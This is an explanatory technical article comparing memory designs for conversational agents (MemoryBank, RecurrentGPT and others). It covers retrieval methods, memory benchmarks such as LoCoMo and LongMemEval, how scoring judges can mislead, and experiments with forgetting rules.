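# Retrieval-augmented memory in conversational agents: MemoryBank, RecurrentGPT and MemGPT compared

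## Why chat agents need outside memory, and how retrieval works

A conversational agent is a program that converses with a person by passing text to a large language model. Retrieval-augmented memory gives the agent access to earlier conversations. The program saves text from past exchanges in a store outside the model, searches the store when a new message arrives, and copies the best matches into the prompt, the text from which the model writes its reply. Three designs from 2023 do this differently. MemoryBank searches with the user's latest message. RecurrentGPT, designed for writing long fiction rather than for chat, searches with a plan that the model has written. In MemGPT, the model moves text in and out of the prompt through function calls, which are commands that the surrounding program carries out.

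Chat agents need outside memory because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. It can use earlier information only if the program includes it in the next prompt. A chat program can follow a conversation only because it sends the earlier turns again with every new message. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work across many sessions, describes the ordinary agent as "stateless between tasks by construction". Whatever the agent gathered during one task disappears at the end unless some program wrote it down.

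The prompt also has a maximum size, the context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), a critique of memory tests, puts the windows of current models at 200,000 to 1 million tokens. Once a history outgrows the window, the program has to leave something out, and the simplest policy is to drop the oldest turns.

Outside memory can help even when the whole history fits in the model's context window, because models often answer less accurately from a long prompt than from a short one that holds the right passages. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, asked GPT-4o questions about a user's past chats. It answered 87.0% correctly when the prompt held only the relevant sessions, and 60.6% when it held the full history of about 115,000 tokens. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Conversational Agents Need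 Explicit Memory?*, found a similar gap. Using the same questions and answering model for both methods, they scored 22.2% by supplying the history and 78.0% by retrieving ten turns from it. Their full-history run kept only the most recent 100,000 tokens, so part of the gap may come from evidence that was cut.

Reading the full history can still work better than retrieval when the history fits in the context window and the answer depends on many scattered pieces of information. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on facts that change and depend on one another. The model scored 63.17% with the full history but only 43.19% with retrieved passages.

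The other common remedy is a running summary. The model condenses old turns into a short text that stays in the prompt, and rewrites it as the conversation goes on. A summary keeps the gist but loses details. If a user mentions that her sister Ana arrives on 14 March and cannot eat peanuts, the model might record only that "the user is expecting a family visit", which is accurate but doesn't help an agent that later has to suggest a menu. Ding and colleagues warn that condensing can delete the exact date or identifier that a later action needs, even when the summary still does well on general recall. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *LycheeMemory V2* that names, time expressions and references between turns are also at risk. Since each new summary is based on the last one, a lost detail does not come back unless somebody mentions it again.

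### Writing and reading

A memory system writes to a store and reads from it. The writing step determines what is stored and in what form. The simplest method saves each turn verbatim. Other systems save a pair of turns, a whole session, a summary of a day, or single facts that a model has extracted, such as "Ana is allergic to peanuts". The piece that a search returns is called the retrieval unit.

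Storing raw turns preserves everything that was said, but the turns are full of pronouns, omissions and relative dates. As Li and colleagues point out, the system has to recover the missing context later. For example, the turn "She can't have those, and she lands next Friday" is hard to find with a question about Ana's diet and hard to interpret once found. A model can rewrite the turn as a self-contained statement, but it then has to select what will matter months later.

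Outside memory can lose information, as Wu and colleagues found when they tested two commercial assistants in August 2024. They asked 97 questions about short histories of three to six sessions. GPT-4o answered 91.8% correctly with the whole history in its prompt, while ChatGPT, running the same model with its own store of user facts, answered 57.7% correctly. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the chat went on. The other assistant, Coze, often failed to record what users had mentioned only indirectly.

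In the scheme that Wu and colleagues use, each entry in a memory store has a key, which the search compares with the query, and a value, which the search returns. The key and value are often the same text, but a system can also use facts extracted from a conversation turn as the key and return the full turn.

Reading from memory begins with a query, which can be the user's message as it stands (a current-turn query) or text the model writes for the purpose (a model-written query). "What should I cook for her?" is a poor current-turn query because it mentions neither Ana nor peanuts.

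A system must also limit how much it retrieves, either to a fixed number of units, k, or to a token budget. The choice affects comparisons between systems because ten sessions may run to thousands of tokens and ten extracted facts to a couple of hundred. Zhou and colleagues found that systems with compact memories could look competitive under a fixed k, but that the advantage often shrank under a fixed token budget. Retrieving too little text leaves out evidence the model needs, while retrieving too much makes that evidence harder to find. Bao and colleagues used 15 passages by default. Returning only one lowered accuracy by 11.73 points and returning 120 lowered it by 14.57, while the settings they tried between 5 and 60 made little difference. The best amount also depends on the model. In the LongMemEval experiments, the small Llama 3.1 8B got sharply worse beyond 3,000 retrieved tokens,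 while GPT-4o was still improving past 20,000.

Last, the program has to place the retrieved text in the prompt, often with dates attached and in chronological order. Wu and colleagues found that the layout of the text and the instructions for reading it affected GPT-4o's accuracy by up to ten points, even when the prompt held exactly the right sessions.

Memory designs differ in what they store, who writes the search query, and what text the prompt includes without a search. The model doesn't depend on a search to find facts already in the prompt, but those facts take up room on every call.

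### Searching by meaning and by keyword

Most of these systems rely on dense retrieval. An embedding model, usually much smaller than the chat model, turns a text into an embedding: a list of numbers, typically several hundred of them, arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The program embeds each unit when it stores it and embeds the query when it searches. It then compares the query's list q with each stored list m by cosine similarity:

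cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. The denominator divides by their lengths as vectors, so only direction affects the score. A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

As an example with two-number embeddings, suppose the query "What can Ana eat?" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), a memory about Ana's peanut allergy has (0.8, 0.6), and a memory about the user's bicycle has (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is just the dot product. The allergy memory scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the bicycle memory scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60. Top-k search returns the k highest-scoring entries, so with k = 1 the allergy memory goes into the prompt. Because the ranking is only relative, searching a store that held only the bicycle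 memory would return that memory, unless the designer had set a minimum score.

Bao and colleagues tested a basic retrieval pipeline with few additions. It writes out the conversation with timestamps, cuts it into windows of 256 tokens that overlap by 32, and embeds each window. For each question, it fetches the 128 windows with the highest cosine similarity. A second model, a cross-encoder, then takes each window together with the question and scores its relevance. The 15 highest-scoring windows go to the model that writes the answer. Without the cross-encoder, accuracy on one collection of tests fell by 3.92 points. The choice of embedding model can matter far more. When Zhou and colleagues replaced all-MiniLM-L6-v2 with the newer Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and changed nothing else, accuracy on LongMemEval-S rose from 63.2% to 78.0%.

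Keyword search is the older method. Its standard formula, BM25, scores a text by the query words that appear in it, gives rare words more weight than common ones, and corrects for the length of the text. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory in the LLM Era*, recommend keyword search where exact wording is critical, as with names and set phrases. It fails when the question and the memory use different words. Penfield Labs cite an example from a newer test in which an agent must connect "I just adopted a rescue dog" with a later question about which pet food to buy. The two share almost no words, so BM25 has almost nothing to match, but an embedding model might place dogs near pet food. Many systems run both searches and merge the results, for example by reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the raw scores and favors texts that rank high on either list.

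### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Most of the evidence on conversational memory comes from two question-answering tests. LoCoMo, from 2024, has 10 long conversations between pairs of named speakers. Li and colleagues count about 600 turns and 16,000 tokens per conversation on average, spread over many sessions. Of the 1,986 questions, 446 are adversarial, meaning the conversation does not support an answer and the correct response is to decline. Most papers leave those out and use the other 1,540, which consist of 841 single-hop questions that one passage can answer, 282 multi-hop questions that need several passages, 321 questions about time, and 96 open-domain questions with looser wording.

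LongMemEval has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant, each with its own chat history. Human experts wrote or rewrote the questions. A language model then simulated the sessions that contain the evidence, often with the user revealing a fact in passing, such as when a user asking for help with car insurance mentions that the car is new. The researchers edited these sessions by hand and scattered them among unrelated chats. The standard version, LongMemEval-S, has about 115,000 tokens of history per question, and a larger version has about 1.5 million. The questions cover recall of single facts, reasoning across sessions, facts that change, and time. Thirty of them have a false premise, to test whether the system says that it has no answer.

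For models like GPT-4.1-mini, LongMemEval-S still measures how well a system selects text. In the comparison by Bao and colleagues, that model scored 65.6% with the full history in the prompt and 87.53% with retrieved passages. Penfield Labs object that the test's 115,000-token histories now fit in most context windows, so it tests long prompts more than memory. The objection is reasonable, and it applies even more to LoCoMo, whose conversations are shorter.

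### F1, language-model judges and why scores disagree

The older way to score an answer is F1, which measures its word overlap with a reference answer. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the reference is "a shell necklace", the answer "She bought a shell necklace" has precision 3/5 and recall 1, so its F1 is 0.75. A fourteen-word answer containing the same phrase scores about 0.35, while the wrong answer "A gold necklace" scores 0.67.

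Researchers handle this weakness in different ways. In *Memory in the LLM Era*, Wu and colleagues shorten every answer in the same way before scoring it. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) instructs models to answer concisely and counts any answer with an F1 of at least 0.5 as correct. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) compares the F1 scores of a model's full response and its final answer line alone. The scores differ enough that the study recommends setting a fixed answer format before testing any memory system.

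Most recent papers therefore add or prefer an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers against the reference. F1 and judged accuracy can rank systems in opposite orders. In the LoCoMo results of Wu and colleagues, MemGAS scores higher than MemTree on F1 (39.21 to 38.53) but lower on judged accuracy (67.21% to 72.85%).

Judges can be too lenient. A LoCoMo judge prompt reproduced in *ERSkill* (2026) tells the judge to be generous and to accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". Penfield Labs wrote deliberately wrong answers to all 1,540 questions and tested them on the judge used in published evaluations. The judge rejected about 89% of the answers with wrong names and dates, but accepted 62.81% of the wrong answers that were vague and on topic. A weak memory system that finds the right conversation but none of the details tends to produce such vague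 answers.

By contrast, *EvalMem* (2026) reports 96.7% agreement between its judge and human markers, and *LongMemEval* reports more than 97% for its own. Both findings probably hold. The agreement figures come from real systems' answers, few of which may be as hard to judge as the ones Penfield Labs designed, and each study used its own judge.

The reference answers contain errors too. Penfield Labs found errors in 99 of the 1,540 (6.4%). One answer names a "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation has only "this beauty" and a picture of a red sports car. In *LazyMem* (2026), three human annotators found a similar rate, 19 in 314. By Penfield Labs' count, a perfect system could score only about 93.6%, but Bao and colleagues report 93.70% for their pipeline with GPT-4.1-mini. Either the judge accepts some answers that don't match a faulty key, or some systems make the same mistakes as the key.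 At scores this high, a one-point difference between two systems means very little.

Scores from different papers are harder still to compare, because the papers rarely run the same test. *Eywa* (2026) notes that they vary in the model that extracts memories, the model that answers, the judge's prompt and version, and the amount of retrieved text. Other papers show how much a single change can matter. *Uni-Mem* (2026) rescored a released system, Memory-R2, with a different judge prompt, and paired Memory-R2's memory with a stronger answering model. *CoMem* (2026) reports its own system's score with and without the adversarial questions, and *EvalMem* replaced the judge model.

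| What changed | System | Effect on the LoCoMo score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prompt | Memory-R2 | 80.99 to 71.26 | *Uni-Mem* |
| Answering model | Memory-R2 | 71.26 to 77.87 | *Uni-Mem* |
| Adversarial questions included | CoMem | 48.64 to 38.27 | *CoMem* |
| Judge model | Seven systems | 0.6 points at most | *EvalMem* |

Changing the judge's instructions moved the score by almost ten points, more than the gap between many rival systems, while changing the judge model hardly affected it. LoCoMo's small size adds to the uncertainty. With only 10 conversations, as *Eywa* notes, errors may cluster within a conversation, so the 1,540 questions may provide less evidence than 1,540 independent ones would. Comparisons are most trustworthy when one team runs all the systems on the same questions, with the same answering model and judge.

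## MemoryBank: stored turns, daily summaries and the user's message as query

*MemoryBank* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a memory system for AI companions, chatbots that a person talks to over many days. The system is meant to help the chatbot recall earlier conversations and adapt to the user's personality. Zhong and colleagues demonstrated it with SiliconFriend, a companion chatbot with three versions. One ran on ChatGPT, and the other two ran on ChatGLM and BELLE, open models with about 6 and 7 billion parameters. They trained the two open models, but not ChatGPT, on 38,000 psychological conversations from the web to make the replies more empathetic.

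### Writing to the store

The program saves every turn of the conversation with a timestamp. The language model then summarizes each day's events from this log, following the instruction "Summarize the events and key information in the content", and later merges the daily summaries into one global summary. It also writes a daily note on the user's traits and emotions and merges these notes into a global portrait of the user's personality.

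MemoryBank keeps the turns in its store, so a search can still find a detail missing from both summaries, such as Ana's peanut allergy in the earlier example.

The portrait is a cruder record, and its usefulness depends on what the model happened to include. Zhong and colleagues show two users asking SiliconFriend what it knows about them and then asking for weekend suggestions. It had noted Linda's interest in new cultures and hobbies, and it suggested a cooking class and a museum visit. It had noted only that Emily seemed open-minded and receptive to advice, and it suggested hiking, cycling or a concert, depending on what she enjoyed. A chatbot with no memory could have given Emily the same suggestions.

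### Reading from the store

MemoryBank treats each conversation turn and each event summary as a separate retrieval unit. It indexes their embeddings with FAISS, a library for fast similarity search, and finds them by dense retrieval, with the current conversation as the query. The open-model versions of SiliconFriend used MiniLM for English embeddings and Text2vec for Chinese.

The program then assembles the prompt from the retrieved texts, the recent conversation, the global event summary and the global portrait. It includes the summary and the portrait whatever the search returns. Zhong and colleagues do not list the daily personality notes among the searchable texts, so the notes seem to affect replies only through the portrait.

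| Text | Writer | How it reaches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation turns | User and chatbot | By search |
| Daily event summaries | Language model | By search |
| Global event summary | Language model | Always included |
| Daily personality notes | Language model | Only through the portrait |
| Global user portrait | Language model | Always included |

Searching with the user's current message takes little computation, just one embedding and one index lookup, but the result depends on how the user phrases the message. In a diagram in the version of the paper that Zhong and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2024, the user mentions that tomorrow is his girlfriend's birthday, the chatbot suggests preparing gifts, and the user asks, "Do you remember the gifts she like?" That last message mentions gifts but doesn't identify "she".

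Whether the search gets that information depends on how much of the conversation goes into the query, which the paper leaves vague. It calls the query "the current context of conversation" in one place and "the user's conversation" in another, and gives no number of turns. Including the earlier turns would bring in the girlfriend and the birthday, but also anything else the two had been discussing, which could pull the query's embedding toward the wrong memories. The design has no second search if the first one returns nothing useful.

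### The forgetting rule

MemoryBank can also forget. Zhong and colleagues took the idea from Hermann Ebbinghaus, the psychologist who measured how quickly people lose what they have learned, and they use a common formula for his forgetting curve:

R = e^(−t/S)

R is retention, a number between 0 and 1, t is the time since the chatbot last recalled the memory, and S is the memory's strength. S starts at 1 when something first comes up in conversation. Each time the chatbot recalls the memory, S rises by 1 and t resets to 0, so a memory recalled often fades more slowly.

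The paper gives no unit for t. If the unit is days, retention falls very fast:

| Recalls so far | S | R after 1 day | R after 3 days | R after 7 days | R after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.0009 | below 0.0001 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.03 | below 0.0001 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

With time measured in days, a new memory would fall to half strength in about 17 hours, and it would need ten recalls to stay above half strength for a week. With time measured in weeks, it would fade much more slowly, with R at 0.37 after seven days.

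The paper also does not explain how the program uses R to decide what to drop. Zhong and colleagues write that a recalled item is one they "forget … with a lower probability", which suggests that R is the chance of keeping a memory. In that case, the result depends on how often the program checks. One check on the third day would keep 5% of unrecalled memories, but a check on each of the three days would keep only about 0.25%, because the chances multiply. The other obvious reading is that the program drops any memory whose R falls below a fixed cut-off. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026), which adopts MemoryBank's formula, uses such a cut-off and counts t in days since last use.

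The paper's main printed example is hard to reconcile with a forgetting rule that measures time in days. On May 3, a simulated user named Gary tells SiliconFriend about stress and poor sleep, and it recommends exercise, music, reading and talking to friends. On May 10 he asks what it had recommended, and all three versions answer correctly. If nothing had recalled that conversation in between, R would have been 0.0009, or a chance of about one in 1,100 that the memory was retained. Switching forgetting off for the test or using a unit longer than a day might explain the result, but the paper doesn't mention either.

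A more basic problem with the rule is that its formula measures significance only by counting recalls, although the abstract describes forgetting based on time and "the relative significance of the memory". A peanut allergy that comes up once in March and matters again in June has the lowest possible strength for those three months, while favorite topics of small talk gain strength every week. If the program counts every text it retrieves as recalled, search mistakes can also make an irrelevant memory harder to forget each time it turns up.

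Zhong and colleagues call the forgetting rule "exploratory and highly simplified". They argued that a companion seems more natural if it forgets minor things from long ago, and did not propose the rule as a way to get more accurate answers.

### The 2023 test

To test recall, Zhong and colleagues had ChatGPT invent 15 users with names, personalities and interests, and play each of them in conversations over ten days. Each day covered at least two topics, and the published version gives the total as about 450. They made one set of conversations in English and one in Chinese, and wrote 194 questions by hand, 97 for each language.

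Human annotators then scored each version of SiliconFriend on four measures. Retrieval accuracy is 1 if the search found the relevant memory and 0 if it did not. Correctness and coherence are each scored 0, 1/2 or 1. The fourth score ranks the three replies to each question, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third.

| Language | Base model | Retrieval accuracy | Correctness | Coherence | Ranking |
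|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | ChatGLM | 0.809 | 0.438 | 0.680 | 0.498 |
| English | BELLE | 0.814 | 0.479 | 0.582 | 0.517 |
| English | ChatGPT | 0.763 | 0.716 | 0.912 | 0.818 |
| Chinese | ChatGLM | 0.840 | 0.418 | 0.428 | 0.510 |
| Chinese | BELLE | 0.856 | 0.603 | 0.562 | 0.565 |
| Chinese | ChatGPT | 0.711 | 0.655 | 0.675 | 0.758 |

In English, the BELLE version found the right memory for about 79 of the 97 questions and the ChatGPT version for 74, but BELLE scored only 0.479 for correctness, against 0.716 for ChatGPT. The Chinese results show the same pattern, with ChatGPT having the worst retrieval but the most correct answers. BELLE often had the right text in its prompt and still failed to answer from it, so a better search would have helped it little. ChatGPT's correctness was close to its retrieval accuracy, which suggests that it used most of the text it received and was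 limited by the search.

These gaps are only a rough measure of how well each model used its memories, because partly correct answers earned half marks and a model could sometimes answer from the global summary, or by guessing, when the search had failed. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the base model from that of the extra training, which only ChatGLM and BELLE had. Zhong and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to the weaker general abilities of the two open models, but training on counseling conversations may also have changed how those models answered plain factual questions. ChatGLM's reply to Gary, for instance, ended by recommending a professional counselor, which was not part of the original advice.

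Retrieval accuracy varies with the base model, which is also odd because the embedding model does the searching. One possible reason is that each base model wrote its own event summaries, which would have changed what was in the index. Another is that the ChatGPT version used a different embedding model, as the paper names MiniLM and Text2vec only for the open-model versions.

The biggest gap in the test is that it had no version of the chatbot without memory. If Gary asked such a model what it had recommended for stress, it might well list exercise, music, reading and talking to friends, and an annotator would have to mark that correct. The paper compares SiliconFriend with plain ChatGLM only on empathy, using an example conversation about a breakup. Zhong and colleagues also did not try putting the whole history in the prompt, or removing the summaries or the portrait to see what each contributed.

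The MemoryBank paper also lists "applicability with and without memory forgetting mechanism" as a contribution, but it reports no scores that compare the two, so its test gives no evidence on whether forgetting helps or hurts.

All three base models are long out of date, and the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Other teams have since tested MemoryBank on LoCoMo, where it did poorly against newer systems, as a later section describes.

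### Later tests of forgetting

Many later systems have borrowed the forgetting curve, usually with changes. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, sorts forgetting rules by whether they depend on time, frequency of use or importance. MemoryBank's rule uses time and frequency. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) keeps the same formula but also raises S for memories that are important, confirmed or emotionally charged, and each further recall increases S by less. It treats a memory as forgotten once R is 0.05 or lower. With MemoryBank's values for S, and t in days, that cut-off would remove a memory three days after its only mention.

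The usual argument for forgetting is that old memories take up space and crowd out useful ones in search results. Space is a weak reason for a single user. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* reports that an embedding takes about 3 kilobytes, so a LoCoMo conversation of 600 turns would need less than 2 megabytes. The stronger claim is that a smaller store gives better answers, and several experiments from 2026 are relevant to it.

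Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, ran the most direct comparison. Their system stores facts as a graph whose nodes represent people, events and preferences and whose edges represent the relations between them. They loaded the histories for all 500 LongMemEval questions into a single graph of 27,021 nodes. They then copied the graph and removed from the copy the nodes that scored lowest on a mix of recent use, frequency of use, number of connections and age. This cut the number of nodes by 9.8% and the storage from 440.6 to 398.6 megabytes. F1 barely changed, from 0.292 to 0.293, while judged correctness fell from 0.300 to 0.284. That fall could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 0.6.

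In a separate experiment, the same team built a separate graph for each question from only the relevant user's history, and judged correctness was 0.454. So accuracy was much lower when the store also held hundreds of unrelated histories, which is the crowding that forgetting is meant to relieve. Removing a tenth of the nodes recovered none of the lost accuracy. Removing more might have helped, but it would also have deleted more of the answers.

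*HeLa-Mem* (2026) also tests its system with forgetting switched off. With forgetting on, the system deletes a memory only if it has weak links to other memories, has been inactive for a long time and has not been used recently. On LoCoMo, F1 was 0.2 to 1.1 points higher without forgetting in all four question categories. However, the printed average is higher with forgetting (34.74) than without it (34.28). No weighting of the four categories could produce that, so at least one of the printed numbers must be wrong. The paper calls the effect minimal and suggests that LoCoMo's conversations are too short for the store to fill up.

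The most favorable results come from *FadeMem* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026). Its system measures time in days and forgets far more slowly than MemoryBank's rule would in the same unit. Its least important memories have half-lives of about 5 days in a short-term layer and 11 days in a long-term one. After 30 days of simulated use, it retained 82.1% of critical facts with 55% of the storage. Mem0, a widely used memory system without this kind of decay, retained 78.4% with 100% of the storage.

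It is not clear how much of this is due to forgetting, because FadeMem also merges related memories and resolves contradictions, and both steps shrink the store. Wei and colleagues removed the merging, the contradiction step and the two layers one at a time, but never the decay. Removing the merging had the largest effect, lowering F1 on LoCoMo's multi-hop questions from 29.43 to 13.63. They also built the 30-day test themselves.

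Decay can do harm if it affects the order of search results. Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, give each fact a weight that falls with the number of conversation turns since its last use, so nothing fades while the user is away. Facts about who the user is never fade. An ordinary fact falls below the cut-off after 46 turns if it is never retrieved, or after 206 turns if it has been retrieved ten times. Ten retrievals therefore slow the decay by a factor of about 4.5, compared with 11 under MemoryBank's rule.

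When Edogun and colleagues added this weight to the ranking formula, what they call answer reachability, apparently the share of questions whose answer is among the retrieved facts, fell by 5.3 points. They left the weight out of the final system. They also move faded facts to an archive that the program searches on every query, rather than deleting them. Their accuracy scores therefore don't show what would happen if faded facts disappeared, as MemoryBank's rule implies they would.

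If each retrieval strengthens a memory, then test questions change the store, and by question 900 the previous 899 have altered it. Edogun and colleagues, whose paper raises this problem, prevented it by opening the store as read-only. The MemoryBank paper mentions no such precaution for its 194 questions.

Several other systems include forgetting, but it did not affect their reported scores, so high scores for these systems are not evidence for the forgetting curve. The tests of the edge-device companion that adopts MemoryBank's formula did not simulate the passage of time. Stored entries do not decay in the version of *ZenBrain* (2026) used for its benchmark comparisons. *HiMem* (2026) describes its forgetting step as a way to limit the size of the store and does not credit it with any of the reported gains.

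The experiments suggest that deleting old, unused memories can save some storage with little harm to answers, but not that it improves them. The tests may somewhat understate the value of forgetting, because questions in LoCoMo and LongMemEval are often about details that came up once, while real users may ask more about recent or recurring matters. None of these studies measured whether forgetting makes a companion seem more natural, which was the original reason for MemoryBank's rule.

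The evidence is better for removing facts that newer ones have replaced, but age and use are poor guides to which facts those are. Suppose a chatbot has recalled a user's old employer nine times, most recently four days ago, and the user mentioned a new employer once, two days ago. With time measured in days, MemoryBank's rule gives the old employer an R of 0.67 and the new one 0.14, so the program would be more likely to drop the current employer.

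Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, instead sort facts by subject and relation, such as a person's employer. When a newer fact fills the same slot, their system marks the older one as replaced and keeps it out of answers about the present. The older fact stays in storage, and the system can still retrieve it for a question about the user's previous job. Li and Li tested the full system with GPT-5.6-Luna, and then two variants, one that left replaced facts active and one that never let the search return them.

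| Test | Full system | Replaced facts left active | Replaced facts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 questions from one LoCoMo conversation | 91.86% | 68.60% | 88.37% |
| 78 LongMemEval questions on changed facts | 93.59% | 60.26% | 91.03% |
| 100 questions on conflicting facts | 74.00% | 51.00% | 65.00% |

Leaving outdated facts active lowered scores by 23 to 33 points, far more than any effect of age-based forgetting in the other studies. Blocking those facts altogether still lowered scores by up to 9 points.

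The first of those losses may be inflated. The answering model receives each fact's status, so in that variant it was given an outdated employer labelled "active", which is worse than no label. The same model also prepared the memories and, on the first two tests, judged the answers. MemoryBank stores a date with each turn but no status. A capable model might therefore work out from the dates which employer is current, provided that the forgetting rule had not already deleted the newer turn and the search returned both.

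## RecurrentGPT: a rewritten summary and the model's plan as query

*RecurrentGPT* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses ChatGPT to write novels one paragraph at a time, with a running summary of the plot and a searchable store of earlier paragraphs. Its closest use to chat is interactive fiction, in which a player chooses or types what the main character does and the program writes what happens next. The design matters for chat memory because its search query is a plan that the model wrote one step earlier.

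### The LSTM analogy

Zhou and colleagues modeled RecurrentGPT on the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network design from 1997. An LSTM reads a sequence one item at a time and carries two lists of numbers from each step to the next. The cell state keeps information over many steps, and the hidden state is the network's output at the current step. At every step, components called gates control how much of the cell state to erase, how much new information to add and how much to pass on. Neither list grows as the network reads, so in principle it can handle a sequence of any length.

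RecurrentGPT has the same loop, with plain text in place of the lists of numbers. An unmodified language model and a fixed prompt template replace the trained network. Each step computes:

o(t+1), x(t+1), h(t+1), c(t+1) = RecurrentGPT(o(t), x(t), h(t), c(t))

| Symbol | Name | Form | Change at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| o | Content | The latest paragraph, 200 to 400 words | New text |
| x | Plan | An outline of the next paragraph, 3 to 5 sentences | New text |
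| h | Short-term memory | A running summary, 10 to 20 sentences | Rewritten |
| c | Long-term memory | Earlier text, stored with embeddings | One entry added |

RecurrentGPT's analogy to an LSTM is loose. An LSTM's cell state has a fixed size, and the network keeps overwriting it. RecurrentGPT's long-term memory is an ordinary memory store that grows with every step, and the program never alters old entries. The summary is closer to the state an LSTM carries from step to step. An LSTM's gates also learn what to keep during training, while RecurrentGPT depends on the instructions in its prompt.

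RecurrentGPT keeps its summary, plan and stored paragraphs as text, so a writer can read and correct any of them.

### One step

Suppose a lighthouse keeper named Mara hides a brass key inside a clock early in a novel. Twenty paragraphs later, ChatGPT finishes a scene and offers three plans for the next one. The writer picks the one in which Mara goes back to the lighthouse to fetch the key before her brother finds it.

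The program embeds this plan and compares it with every paragraph in the store. A copy of the code on Hugging Face retrieves the two paragraphs with the highest cosine similarity. Ideally, one of them is the scene with the clock. The program puts both into a prompt with the summary, the plan and the full text of the latest paragraph. It also adds a line inviting ChatGPT to introduce a new character in about one step out of ten, chosen at random.

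A single call to ChatGPT then produces the next paragraph, a new summary and three new plans. Before rewriting the summary, ChatGPT has to explain which sentences are no longer necessary for the story and what it should add. The rest of the summary should stay mostly the same, and the new version must not exceed 20 sentences or 500 words.

After the model writes a new paragraph, the program adds the previous one to the store. The new paragraph goes into the next prompt in full and enters the store one step later. This delay keeps the search from returning text already in the prompt.

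A person can choose one of the three plans, edit one or write another. For automatic runs, Zhou and colleagues replaced the person with more prompts to ChatGPT. In the Hugging Face copy, this simulated writer expands the new paragraph to twice its length and revises the plan into an outline of five to seven sentences, which becomes the search query. The web demo's code applies the same revision to a plan that a person has chosen or edited, so the model always writes the demo's query.

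RecurrentGPT's plan usually names the people, places and objects in the coming scene, so it avoids the trouble MemoryBank has with a message like "Do you remember the gifts she like?" ChatGPT can name them because its prompt includes the summary and the latest paragraph when it writes the plan. But the plan can only mention what is in that prompt. If the summary has dropped an object, such as a key, and no retrieved paragraph mentions it, ChatGPT is unlikely to propose a scene about it, and the search will not retrieve it.

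Using the plan as the query also suits fiction better than conversation. RecurrentGPT has a plan for the next paragraph before it searches, but a chat user can change the subject at any time. A chatbot would have to write its plan after reading the user's message, which adds a model call before each search. A later section covers tests of queries written this way.

### Summaries or full paragraphs?

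The RecurrentGPT paper describes the long-term memory in two ways. In the introduction, the memory stores summaries of all earlier paragraphs, and the project description by aiwaves-cn, the account that published the official code, repeats this. In the method section, RecurrentGPT instead embeds the content it generates at each step.

The code supports the second description. It appends the whole paragraph to the store and embeds that text without summarizing it first. A separate adaptation by Kun has the same lines. Both are copies made by other people, so Zhou and colleagues may have used a different version in their experiments, but both match the method section.

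RecurrentGPT therefore applies raw-history retrieval to fiction. Only the running summary loses information. The store keeps the exact wording of the scene with the clock throughout the novel, and the model can retrieve it if a later plan resembles the scene closely enough.

### The human comparisons

Zhou and colleagues tested RecurrentGPT on six genres. The science fiction, romance and fantasy novels were about 6,000 words long, and the horror, mystery and thriller novels about 3,000. They sampled 20 novels per genre and assigned three annotators to each. The annotators read one novel by RecurrentGPT and one by another system, in random order. They marked which was more interesting and which was more coherent, or marked the two as indistinguishable.

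One baseline was a rolling window, in which ChatGPT continues the story as the oldest text drops out of the prompt. The others, RE3 and DOC, outline the whole story before writing it. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt both with ChatGPT, leaving out a component of DOC that needs access to the model's weights. They also compared RecurrentGPT with versions that lacked one of its memories, and with a version that ran on GPT-4. In each pair of scores below, RecurrentGPT's comes first.

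| Compared with | Science fiction, interesting | Science fiction, coherent | Fantasy, interesting | Fantasy, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window | 94.7 to 7.8 | 86.5 to 14.3 | 95.9 to 6.5 | 85.1 to 13.7 |
| RE3 | 68.3 to 31.9 | 65.7 to 28.5 | 63.8 to 35.1 | 62.0 to 33.8 |
| DOC | 66.1 to 30.7 | 59.3 to 38.1 | 61.0 to 31.2 | 56.5 to 40.3 |
| No short-term memory | 58.9 to 44.2 | 65.1 to 31.0 | 55.3 to 47.7 | 64.1 to 33.5 |
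| No long-term memory | 51.4 to 40.0 | 71.3 to 27.8 | 57.5 to 46.2 | 68.9 to 38.7 |
| GPT-4 version | 21.3 to 73.4 | 28.1 to 64.9 | 27.1 to 71.7 | 24.8 to 70.5 |

Annotators strongly preferred RecurrentGPT to the rolling window, and preferred it by a smaller margin to the systems that plan ahead. Removing either memory made the novels significantly less coherent, but the differences in interest were not statistically significant. In science fiction, removing the long-term memory produced wider coherence gaps than removing the summary, but this does not show that the long-term memory matters more because, according to the paper, results from different pairings are not comparable.

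Some pairs of percentages add up to more than 100 and others to less, so no single way of counting ties explains them all. Also, 94.7% doesn't match any whole number of judgments out of the 60 that 20 novels and three annotators would give. The large gaps are probably real, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

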